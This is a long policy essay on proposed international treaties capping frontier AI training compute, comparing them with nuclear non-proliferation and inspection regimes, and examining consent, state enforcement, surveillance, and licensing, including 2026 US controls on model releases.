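Kenya's consent to the treaty is sound if the council wins it with an offer, such as a security guarantee and time on foreign computers. If the council says it will otherwise freeze Kenya's trade or disable a data centre in Nairobi, that is a threat. Refusing to sell Kenya AI chips falls between the two. No one owes Kenya chips, and a single supplier that declines to sell does it no wrong. But Kenyan buyers could buy chips before the treaty, and if every supplier refuses at once, they lose access to a market that was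 open to them.

Scher and colleagues describe access to chips as a "positive incentive" to join, but Article I of their text also bars non-parties from owning or operating AI chips that could be dangerous if unsupervised. This would cover chips they have already bought. The notes describe the incentive as being able to make and keep chips "without a protective response from other states", so part of the incentive is that other states won't disable a member's data centres. The treaty agency would also have to authorise any sale to non-parties of ordinary chips made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, which dates from about 2011. A country that stayed out could need the agency's permission to keep importing chips for its phone and car factories.

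Some threats are justified. The police threaten arsonists with prison, and nobody thinks the arsonist's consent matters. If a large training run could kill everyone, no state has a right to carry one out and others may stop it. But that only justifies making a state stop, not making it accept Washington and Beijing as judges of what its universities may train. One test of the powers' aims would be whether they would sell chips to a country that kept every limit and admitted neutral inspectors but refused to recognise the council. Something like the Taiwan arrangement would make that possible. If the powers still refused to sell, they would be using the chips to gain authority, because the country would already have met their safety demands.

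*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that China and the NATO countries will agree on a treaty and press other countries to sign it, because the danger extends to all of humanity.

Small states already face pressure from each of the two powers. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026) reported in August that Washington was about to tell numerous countries to choose between its AI coalition and Beijing's. China's rival offer includes a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which a conference there agreed to set up in July, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). Malaysia had no vote on the US Commerce Department's November rule on overseas data centres, which would require licences there and in four other countries, according to Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026).

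For now, a government that dislikes one power's terms can approach the other. If the two powers ran a joint council, it would lose that option. A treaty between them might therefore make Malaysia safer but leave it with less choice than it has now.

### Threatening China into a deal

One of the two deciders could also come under pressure. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring about cooperation under a deal that binds both sides. A year and a half earlier, in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) called international collaboration the rational response to Chinese progress.

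Such a threat by the United States would invalidate China's consent if carrying it out would leave China worse off than before the bargaining began. Refusing to sell China the best new American chips would only withhold a benefit, because China has no claim to them. Cutting off ordinary trade or sabotaging Chinese data centres would make China worse off.

Older chips are harder to classify. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, in January 2026 the United States stopped presuming that it would refuse sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, and began reviewing eligible buyers case by case. Restoring the old presumption would look more like ending a favour than making a threat, because China has had case-by-case review for less than a year and was never promised it.

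But the United States controls the baseline. It can tighten its rules in November and then offer in December to relax them in return for a signature, which makes the offer part of a threat. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes American policy as undecided between making deals with China and strictly enforcing its controls on chips and compute. The fairest baseline is probably the position before either side started tightening controls to gain bargaining power.

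In the proposal's favour, the United States would accept limits too. China could also refuse to sign, because it has strong models and makes some of its own chips, and the MIRI draft would give it a veto afterwards. Even with the threat, China would be much freer than Malaysia to decide whether to sign.

It's less clear that a threat is needed. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) agrees that both would gain from it, but finds that mutual racing is an equilibrium too, where neither side would do better by changing course alone. If China races only because it expects America to race, good inspections should be enough to change its mind. A threat adds something only if China would rather race even when it could verify American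 restraint, and in that case its signature would be worth least.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* already sees little willingness in Beijing to make and keep robust safety commitments. The MIRI draft relies on each country's own police to find hidden chips, and Chinese police could search slowly if their government felt it had signed under duress.

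### The nuclear bargain

The closest precedent for unequal membership is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970. It lets the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China keep their arsenals because they had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. Every other party promises never to acquire such weapons and accepts IAEA inspections. In return, they are promised access to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties, including the five, agree to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All five still have nuclear weapons more than half a century later.

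In one respect the MIRI draft is fairer, because the United States and China would obey the same training ban as everyone else. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the plan's drawbacks. But a freeze also favours the countries that got there first, much as the 1967 cut-off did. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, and those would stay in use. A country without one could not train its own while the ban lasted, though it could run the many that developers have released openly.

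The nuclear treaty is much fairer than the MIRI agreement about who makes the rules. Its text set out the main duties before states signed, so Mexico knew in 1968 what it was giving up. An amendment needs a majority of all the parties as well as the agreement of the five nuclear-weapon states. A country that joined the MIRI agreement would be accepting whatever limits the United States and China later agreed on.

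The nuclear treaty has 191 parties, which shows that states will accept unequal terms for decades if they get something in return. A country without nuclear weapons is safer when its neighbours have none. But some states may not have joined freely. South Korea ratified in 1975 while the United States was pressing it to drop a secret weapons programme.

The nuclear treaty's wide membership also doesn't prove that it stops the states that matter most. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons, and North Korea built them after joining and leaving. People generally credit the treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down, and four exceptions in half a century is a decent record for nuclear weapons. But Scher and colleagues consider a single exception for superintelligence comparable to a mass thermonuclear exchange. So their treaty can't allow holdouts the way the nuclear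 treaty has, and the nuclear treaty's wide membership is weak evidence that states would willingly join a stricter one.

### What it would cost to give others a say

**Seats for affected states.** The If Anyone Builds It draft already has a council with ten elected members. If those members have no veto, they should add little delay, and the thirty-day emergency power covers the cases where delay is dangerous. The main drawback is weaker secrecy, because more governments would see what inspectors find, including algorithms the treaty is meant to contain. The full council could vote on thresholds, budgets and appointments while a smaller group handled the technical details. Members should also lose their vote on inspections of their own sites, which would improve security without slowing decisions.

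Under weighted voting, a country's share of the votes can differ greatly from its influence over the result. If votes followed each country's share of the world's AI chips, and the United States had 60 per cent, China 15 and everyone else 25, the United States would win every simple majority vote and China's 15 per cent would make no difference. Votes by population would have the opposite fault, since countries with hardly any chips could outvote those that have to give them up. A double majority, like the one the Montreal Protocol uses for ozone controls, would avoid both problems, because any lasting change to a threshold would need the support of the United States, China and most of the other parties. The drawback is that the other parties could hold up an urgent limit until they got something in return, perhaps chips.

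Shared access to compute would give states without chips a benefit to offset the ban, much as the nuclear treaty promises peaceful technology. Shipping chips abroad is the riskier way to provide it, because a government that seized a shared cluster of 1,000 H100s and ran them at half speed could pass 10^24 FLOP in a little over three weeks.

Remote access is safer, because the chips stay in monitored buildings, but the host country can cut it off in a quarrel. A compromise is to place chips abroad and link them with slow cables. Scher and colleagues note that, with the algorithms of 2025, such a cluster can run existing models but can't train large new ones. This compromise only works while existing models are safe to run. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if someone builds a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would have to monitor the running of models too, even on small clusters.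 Sharing therefore becomes more dangerous the longer governments wait to agree.

**Review conferences** barely slow a treaty down, but they may achieve almost nothing. The parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty hold one every five years, and those of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. Five years is also far too long for AI, because at the past rate of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 243-fold between conferences. Miotti's annual meeting is closer to the right interval.

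An annual conference would be more useful if it had the power to act, such as by cancelling a threshold change with a two-thirds vote. It would need to review inspections as well as limits. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that the world's stock of compute keeps growing even during a pause that everyone obeys, so each year a secret project could more quickly reach the frontier at which development was paused. Inspections that were good enough at the start might not be enough five years later.

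An expiry date gives bargaining power to states that have no say in a treaty's decisions, because the states that do decide need their agreement to renew it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years. When its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995, the countries without nuclear weapons gave up their best means of holding the five nuclear-armed members to their promise to disarm.

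*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that most proposals to limit AI development include an eventual end to the limits, since a permanent halt would also give up AI's benefits. Under the MIRI draft, the end depends on safety, and no date is set. That is understandable, because with a fixed date every laboratory would know when to have its chips and staff ready for a race.

It would be safer to let the council's powers expire and leave the ban in force. The United States and China would lose their authority to change the limits after, say, five years unless most of the other parties renewed it. If those parties refused, the last agreed limits would stay in place. But the limits would become less effective every year as algorithms improved, so a long refusal would put everyone at risk, including the states that had refused.

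## Processes run by governments

Whoever sits on its council, a treaty on AI computing power needs people to find chips, count them and monitor their use. Under the MIRI draft, most of these people would work for national governments, so the tasks would be state-managed processes. American police would be carrying out one such process if they traced a cluster of chips to a warehouse in Ohio. Chinese inspectors visiting that warehouse under the treaty would be too, because they answer to Beijing.

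Government-run processes differ from state ownership of AI. Scher and colleagues would let companies keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, so officials would supervise the machines but not run them. Under private self-regulation, a company such as OpenAI chooses its own auditors and can stop inviting them. A treaty agency's own staff answer to the head of the agency, not to any one government. In the MIRI draft, the agency mostly coordinates inspectors sent by governments, while in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, the agency does more of the checking itself.

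### Who does what in the MIRI draft

| Task | Who acts | Who checks | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding existing chips | National police, regulators and intelligence services | Other parties' inspectors and intelligence services | Any party can take a concern to the council |
| Moving chips to declared sites | Owners, on their government's orders | Inspectors who accompany the chips | The treaty agency can refuse a transfer |
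| Monitoring production | Governments, which the agency coordinates | The agency | The United States or China can veto sales of chip-making machines |
| Watching chips in use | Inspectors at the site | The agency, which sets the methods | The United States or China can veto the methods |
| Surprise inspections | Inspectors whom accuser and accused both accept | The council | The United States or China can block the visit |
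| Gathering intelligence | Each government's own services | Rival services | No party may obstruct lawful collection |
| Sanctions and force | Individual governments | The council, afterwards in the case of force | The United States or China can block a ruling against itself |

Each party would have 120 days to find every cluster bigger than 16 H100s, move it to a declared site and send the agency a register. Owners would have to report what they have. Officials would compare these reports with manufacturers' sales records, question the technicians who build data centres, and run stings to catch smugglers. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

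The 120-day deadline doesn't match the draft's own timetable. Under the schedule in an appendix, officials register clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100, but don't finish registering the smallest until the second year. A government that kept to this schedule could be in breach of the treaty for more than a year, and a rival could complain whenever it suited them.

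Finding hidden chips is also the part of enforcement that will fail first as dangerous models need less compute, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The paper uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings for only 15 per cent. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and had no power to demand records, so governments should do better. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

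Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100s would move into larger buildings, and their owners could use them remotely. Every move would need two weeks' notice and the agency's approval. A broken chip would count as working until the agency certified its destruction.

New chips are much easier to track because so few factories can make them. Officials would follow each one from the factory to a declared data centre, and a factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this tracking to keep working even if the compute threshold falls a long way, since a chip factory is harder to hide than a data centre.

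Inspectors at a declared site could install cameras and power meters, and rerun a job to check whether the operator had described it truthfully. If the inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

The draft relies heavily on spying to monitor activity away from the declared sites. Each government would use its own satellites and intercepted signals, and would promise not to hide from other governments' surveillance. This has a Cold War precedent. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for years, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and intelligence instead, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). A few thousand chips are much harder to see from orbit than a missile silo, so the draft also depends on whistleblowers, whom the parties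 would have to protect from retaliation and offer asylum.

A government that suspected a breach would notify the accused state, which would have five days to explain. The council could then order more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. On credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, any party could sabotage or bomb the data centre as a last resort, as long as it said publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. The council would review the attack afterwards. Because the council needs consensus, the United States and China, but no other country, could each block a ruling that its own attack was unjustified.

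### How nuclear inspectors divide the work

Nuclear safeguards are the checks meant to keep civilian uranium and plutonium out of weapons. Under the IAEA's model agreement, each state keeps accounts of its own nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors test those accounts with their own measurements. For example, a fuel plant that starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 180 should have 520 on its books. If the year-end count finds 518, the inspectors have to judge whether measurement error could explain the two-kilogram difference.

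A state may object to individual inspectors, but if it keeps refusing them, the matter goes to the IAEA's board. The board can act without proof of cheating if the inspectors are unable to verify that no material has gone to weapons, so a state gains little by obstructing them. The state also cannot take such a finding to arbitration.

Accounts are useful only for material that somebody has recorded. For years nuclear inspectors concentrated on what states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. In March 1995 the IAEA's board restated that inspectors should verify that a state's declarations are complete as well as correct (IAEA, 2013).

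Nuclear inspectors have had some success in detecting undeclared activity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) credits the IAEA with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment plants in the early 2000s, and with spotting discrepancies in North Korea's declarations a decade earlier. Governments were much less successful at correcting violations. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons. The dispute over Iran lasted more than two decades, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

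*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) faults Security Council politics and the voluntary status of the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access but which the most worrying states can decline. Ansari expects any "IAEA for AI" to depend on states' consent in the same way.

Counting chips also reveals less than accounting for uranium. Missing uranium leaves a gap in the accounts, but a chip used for a month in an illegal training run is still in its rack afterwards. Inspectors therefore have to know how owners use their chips as well as how many they have. Without measurements of use, an agency modelled on the IAEA could not make reliable findings.

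### Two rivals that inspect each other

Brazil and Argentina have inspected each other's nuclear sites for 35 years. In the 1980s both had advanced nuclear programmes, neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and each worried about what the other was building. Their presidents issued joint declarations between 1985 and 1990. In January 1991 the two countries exchanged lists of their nuclear material and facilities and began informal inspections, six months before they signed an agreement. A participant recalled in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session* that the original idea was for each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's, with no new organisation.

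Brazil and Argentina created a joint inspection agency, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Both countries supply inspectors, who inspect only the other country's sites to keep the results impartial. *30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021) describes the routine. Inspectors collect seals and instruments at headquarters, weigh and sample material at the site, and report any discrepancy. Headquarters reviews their work and informs the inspected country's own nuclear authority, which still exists alongside ABACC. If nobody can explain a discrepancy, ABACC's governing commission takes it up with the government concerned, and a government in breach must correct the problem.

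Marzo and colleagues call the model a success, though they work for ABACC. In 2025, ABACC carried out 119 inspections and had 75 facilities under its safeguards. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said that the system helped to end a potentially disastrous arms race.

The nuclear inspections between Brazil and Argentina are a weaker precedent for the United States and China than they look. The two countries had spent years repairing their relations before the first inspection, and neither had a bomb. Their experience is better evidence that mutual inspections can preserve trust than that they can create it. Still, they traded lists and visited a few sites before signing anything, which took little effort, and Washington and Beijing could do the same with their ten largest data centres.

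Rivals can also collude. Brazil and Argentina could have agreed to overlook each other's secrets, and other countries would have had no way to know. The IAEA has therefore inspected both countries as well since 1994, and it has to reach its own conclusions. The MIRI draft has no outside body to check on the United States and China, so a country such as France would have to trust that they weren't both cheating.

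### The case for state control

The argument for giving these tasks to governments is that only a state can compel people to comply, protect the secrets involved and answer to other states for a breach.

A treaty agency has no police, so if a warehouse owner refuses entry, only the state can lawfully force the door, within the limits its own law puts on searches. But much of the work needs no force: Epoch AI traced 78 per cent of the chips to their owners without any legal powers. Police are necessary for the remaining chips, but a government's power to force entry is no reason to let it also choose which sites to search or certify what was found there.

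The claim about secrets holds for intelligence services but not for companies. Intelligence services are reluctant to share their sources with an international body, though some have given the IAEA satellite images and documents about Iran. A company, however, may fear a rival government more than it fears an international agency. The IAEA is not allowed to tell any other state what it learns about a plant, and a French laboratory would have good reason to prefer that rule to the one in the MIRI draft.

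When a state's officials breach a treaty, international law holds the state responsible, so other states can demand an explanation and retaliate if they don't get one. Companies are harder to hold accountable because they can go bankrupt or move. But the United States and China could each veto any council judgment against themselves.

So governments have to do whatever requires force. The argument gives them no claim to decide whether they have done it properly.

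### Governments as judges of their own conduct

An American official who found an illegal cluster at an American company would have reasons to ignore it, including jobs and the lead over China, and a Chinese official would have similar reasons. The usual remedy is to let other countries demand a surprise inspection. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have had that right since 1997, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that none has ever used it. They may have lacked good enough cause, or they may have held back because demanding an inspection is also an accusation and invites one in return.

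Inspectors could instead visit sites chosen at random, so that no government had to accuse another. This would work well for declared data centres but badly for hidden ones. The MIRI draft allows at most 20 surprise inspections a year in any one country. If intelligence narrowed the search for a secret cluster to 200 buildings, inspecting 20 at random would give a one-in-ten chance of finding it in the first year, and the training run might be over in weeks.

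### Regulators under political pressure

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, relies on national AI regulators that are independent of politicians and strong enough to stop training runs or dissolve companies. That is a lot to expect in China. The government set up a separate regulator for electricity in 2003 and merged it into the national energy administration ten years later. In 2020 regulators halted the share sale of the finance company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start, shortly after its founder criticised them in public. Chinese regulators can evidently be forceful when the leadership wants them to be, but they are much less likely to be able to stop a project the leadership wants.

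Local officials can also undermine enforcement. During China's campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their factories. This changed when Beijing sent its own inspectors. A city with a leading AI laboratory would have the same motive to protect it.

A treaty could require regulators to be competent and subject to outside checks, rather than independent. China's civil nuclear industry is the model. Its regulators belong to ministries under Party control, but they are technically capable and work alongside IAEA inspectors. This example overstates how well the approach would work for compute, though, because China and the United States are two of the five recognised nuclear powers and choose which of their sites to offer for inspection. Neither has ever let the IAEA look for undeclared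 material across its whole territory, which is roughly what a compute treaty would require.

American regulators are vulnerable to politics too. Scher and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, as a precedent for watching data centres. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners without alleging any misconduct.

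Stronger central control would help with a disobedient province. But it would make things worse if the central government itself decided to cheat, because no official at home could object and foreign inspectors would be the only remedy.

### Monitoring and repression

Each party to the MIRI agreement would have an office to punish forbidden research. Officials could track where AI researchers work, and auditors from the United States and China could be placed inside some organisations. The number of people affected would depend on how widely the authorities applied these measures. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, while the main chip companies employ around a million people. A government that wanted to silence a troublesome computer scientist could accuse her of restricted research, and other parties might approve because they believed it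 was enforcing the treaty.

Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could misuse these powers, but argue that the current race is far more dangerous. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. To protect against misuse, they suggest narrow powers, transparency and shared international control.

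This reply is strongest if superintelligence is both close and controllable, but Scher and colleagues expect that, on the current path, nobody would be able to control it. The alternative to the treaty would then be extinction, which is a stronger reason to accept some surveillance but has little to do with dictatorship. If superintelligence does turn out to be controllable, the danger from a few powerful owners is real, but a halt lasting decades is harder to justify. In both cases, the reply compares the whole treaty with no treaty, so it doesn't show that a treaty has to track researchers as well as chips. That depends on their separate argument that better algorithms would otherwise make the cap ineffective.

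Some of the protections are also weak. When foreign officials interview a researcher, her own government may supervise the interview, so a Chinese scientist who knew about a secret project might have to describe it in front of a Chinese official. The draft promises asylum to people who report violations of the treaty, and it should promise the same to people whom a government persecutes in the treaty's name.

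### A secret military training run

In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that large secret government AI sites probably didn't exist yet but soon might. If the American or Chinese defence ministry put 5,000 H100s in a building on an army base, the chips would draw around five megawatts, half the power at which satellites can reliably detect a site. Running at half speed, they would pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in under five days and reach ten times that in about seven weeks.

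If a government broke the treaty through a classified project, its own police would be no help, because they work for that government. A foreign intelligence service might notice a gap in a manufacturer's sales records, since the project would still have to obtain chips. An engineer might reveal it, at the risk of prison. But if another power then asked for an inspection, the accused government could veto both the inspection and any ruling that it had broken the treaty. The accuser could protest, impose its own sanctions or attack a military base in a country with nuclear weapons.

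In a council of two, taking away the accused government's vote wouldn't make the ruling fair, because the accuser would then decide alone. A fair ruling needs members who are neither the accuser nor the accused. A great power might still refuse to let the inspectors in, but the council could treat the refusal as a failure to show that nothing was wrong, as the IAEA's board would.

Publicly known military computers raise a harder problem. El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, uses more than 44,000 processors to simulate nuclear warheads. Those processors can also train AI models, and at half speed they could perform 10^24 operations on 16-bit numbers in about half a day. The US government will not let Chinese inspectors read the machine's files.

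Nuclear safeguards let a state withdraw uranium from inspection for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel. The state tells the IAEA how much it has taken but does not have to disclose classified details. Checks resume when the uranium returns to civilian use, and inspectors can weigh what has come back. This would not work for El Capitan, the US supercomputer used for nuclear weapons research, because a training run does not use up the hardware, so checking that it is all still there would not reveal whether a run had taken place.

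The MIRI draft allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, along with technical limits on the chips. Slow cables between El Capitan's processors would prevent large-scale training, but would also cripple its warhead simulations. Engineers could try to lock the machine to the 64-bit numbers that physicists use, since AI developers train with shorter ones. But El Capitan can perform about 2.8 × 10^18 operations a second on 64-bit numbers, and at half that speed it would still pass 10^24 operations in about eight days.

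If the treaty exempted government-run machines, the United States and China could secretly use them for training runs that a French company could not do even with permission. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft concedes that lighter monitoring for some sites could make the treaty look unfair, especially if the decisions about it are unbalanced. A short public list of exempt machines, with a limit on their combined size, would at least show other countries how much unsupervised computing power they were being asked to accept.

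## Licensing chips, data centres and training runs

Everyone without an exemption would need a licence, meaning prior permission that comes with conditions and that the authority can withdraw.

Registration, certification and informal pressure resemble licensing, but they differ in what happens to a company that goes ahead without permission. Under licensing, going ahead is itself illegal. Under registration, the company breaks the law only if it fails to inform the authorities. Under certification, an assessor confirms that a product, company or country meets a standard. Going without a certificate may be legal, but customers and suppliers can refuse to deal with anyone who lacks one. Under informal pressure, there is no rule to break, and the company complies because officials could harm it in some other way.

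### What a licence can cover

| Object | What the authority decides | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Chip transfers | Who may receive these chips | Misuse after delivery |
| Facilities | Whether a data centre is secure and open to inspectors | An illegal run inside a legal building |
| Training runs | Whether a developer may train a particular model | Training on hidden chips |
| Model releases | Whether the public may use a finished model | Use inside the company, or theft |

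Officials who license a training run have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield suggests that the developer submit a safety case, a structured argument like those required for nuclear plants. It would include evidence about the model's likely capabilities, its security and the planned tests.

A release licence lets testers examine the trained model, but by then it could be stolen and its developer may already be using it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites evidence that models can reach dangerous capability levels in internal use before the public sees them. A treaty meant to stop certain models from existing therefore has to license training, even though the evidence about a model is poorer at that stage.

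Licensing chips and data centres makes it harder to train a model without permission. Belfield would let companies build up large stocks of advanced chips only if they accept oversight of their training. A data centre's licence could also require a minimum standard of security. According to Belfield, no company in September 2024 had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably keep out criminal gangs, but keeping out a foreign intelligence service would require a higher one.

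### One application from start to finish

Suppose a company in Lyon wants to train a model that predicts the side effects of drugs, using 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the limit in both the MIRI draft and the If Anyone Builds It draft. The run would take a thousand H100s about twelve days at half speed.

Under Article IV of the If Anyone Builds It text, the French government reports a training run to the treaty agency before it starts, with all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. Agency staff get supervised access to the data, and can refuse the run if that access is inadequate. They also approve in advance a set of small changes that the company may make during the run. This is sensible because developers constantly adjust their methods.

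If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the run is approved. But the agency can extend this period as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time. France may appeal against excessive delay to the agency's director or to the Executive Council. The company cannot appeal, and Article IV provides no appeal against a refusal. Because the director also runs the office that caused the delay, only the council can review it from outside the agency.

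These extensions could easily cost more than the training. If the company rents its thousand chips at $2 an hour each, the run costs about $560,000, and holding the chips idle for 30 days costs $1.44 million. It could avoid the idle cost by booking the chips after approval, but only if it knew roughly when approval would come. An understaffed agency would have a strong incentive to extend almost every review, since it would otherwise have to let runs proceed without reading the applications. A better rule would allow one extension of fixed length, with written reasons, and then require a decision that the company could appeal.

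During the run, the agency can ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, the agency can pause the run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. A problem in a Korean laboratory could therefore stop the work in Lyon. Article IV sets no time limit on a pause and doesn't require the agency to publish its evidence.

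The emergency power in ARI's blueprint for American law is much narrower. An order to halt a model takes effect immediately but lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. The court can extend the order only if it finds substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and the order lapses if the court doesn't rule within a fixed period. A treaty could use an independent panel in place of the court. It should probably keep the run paused while the panel deliberates, since wrongly resuming a run might do much more damage than the financial loss from wrongly pausing one. But the agency should have to produce its evidence within days.

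Article IV also lets two-thirds of the Executive Council, or ten of its fifteen governments, authorise exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. These exceptions can cover training runs above 10^24 FLOP, so the draft's flat ban is effectively a licensing system for applicants with enough political support on the council.

A French company would be better off under the *If Anyone Builds It* draft than under the MIRI draft. The MIRI draft leaves the decision to American and Chinese inspectors, while the *If Anyone Builds It* draft gives it to the agency's own staff, who keep what they learn confidential unless they find a violation.

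### What would make a refusal acceptable

Suppose the agency refuses the licence, but the company believes, perhaps rightly, that its drug model is harmless. Any reason the company has to obey must then come from how the agency reached its decision.

The agency must publish its criteria, because the company could hardly accept a refusal based on a rule it could not have known. Whoever decides must have nothing to gain from the answer, which rules out officials from a rival's government. The agency must give written reasons so that the company can correct its application or show that the agency made a mistake. It must also face a deadline, or it could block the project by never answering and never have to justify doing so. Somebody else must be able to review the decision, since even careful officials make mistakes. A state laboratory that filed the same application should get the same answer,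 or the rule protects the government's own projects from competition.

As written, Article IV does well on equal treatment because it covers training runs by governments as well as by companies. But only a government can file the report. If a company is out of favour with its government, its application might never reach the agency, so it would need a way to file directly.

The agency would have good reason to keep some of its tests secret, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass them. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests combining classified tests with a public screen, based on computation or capability, so that developers know whether they face review. In a treaty, the public part would also have to define what counts as failing.

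### How Washington held back models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government began to control the release of powerful models without a public set of rules. It was concerned about hacking after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that told the security agencies to build a classified benchmark of hacking abilities and design a framework under which developers could volunteer a model for review before release (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, 2026). The review could take up to 30 days, and the order stated that it created no mandatory licence. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the administration wanted to balance America's lead in AI with concerns about cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

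Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked it to limit the release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a general release. This chronology comes from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that frequently criticises Trump. The think tank nonetheless concedes that the action against Mythos may have been justified and that another administration might have done the same.

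ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, quotes two people familiar with the matter as saying that officials now choose which organisations get early access to the models. But a White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve releases by private companies.

By the definitions above, the controls on Anthropic's models were a legal restriction, while OpenAI's delay resulted from informal pressure. The delay came soon after the controls, and OpenAI could see what might happen if it refused. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI still objected publicly to such a process becoming the long-term default.

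The practice did well on speed, because OpenAI waited only twelve days, but failed badly on publishing its criteria. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House had finished its framework by 1 August but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approach an "almost vibes-based system" in remarks that PYMNTS reprinted.

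It is harder to tell whether the officials were impartial. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February, including over an attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk, and a writer for Transformer suspected that the June controls continued that quarrel. But the Mythos models were good at hacking, and the government also held back OpenAI, even though that company had signed a contract with the department. Outsiders can't rule out either explanation without written reasons, so an honest government should want to publish them.

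OpenAI also had no decision to appeal, because officially it had only agreed to a request. Informal pressure can therefore leave a company less protected than a formal licence would. Just Security argues that the president would need authority from a statute to make the system mandatory, which the June order does not invoke. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) concluded that comprehensive licensing of models and hardware would almost certainly need new legislation. Members of Congress have since introduced several bills.

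Applicants did not have equal access to the rules either. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House showed the framework to selected companies in August and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from left and right asked for it to be published, arguing that secrecy helps the biggest laboratories. The rules themselves may burden small developers less than the secrecy does, because *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would exempt cheaper open models, though developers can make little use of an exemption whose terms they can't read.

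Anthropic itself accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, so the dispute is mainly about procedure. The same dispute would arise under a compute treaty, because American officials who are used to deciding in private would help design the treaty agency.

### China's draft export list

China has been more open about its criteria. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, a proposal to add 40 technologies to the national list of banned and restricted exports. Twenty-three concern AI, including large models, AI agents and computing clusters. The public could comment until 15 November. In the meantime, companies must register before they sell such technology abroad, license it to foreign users or pass control of it to a foreign owner.

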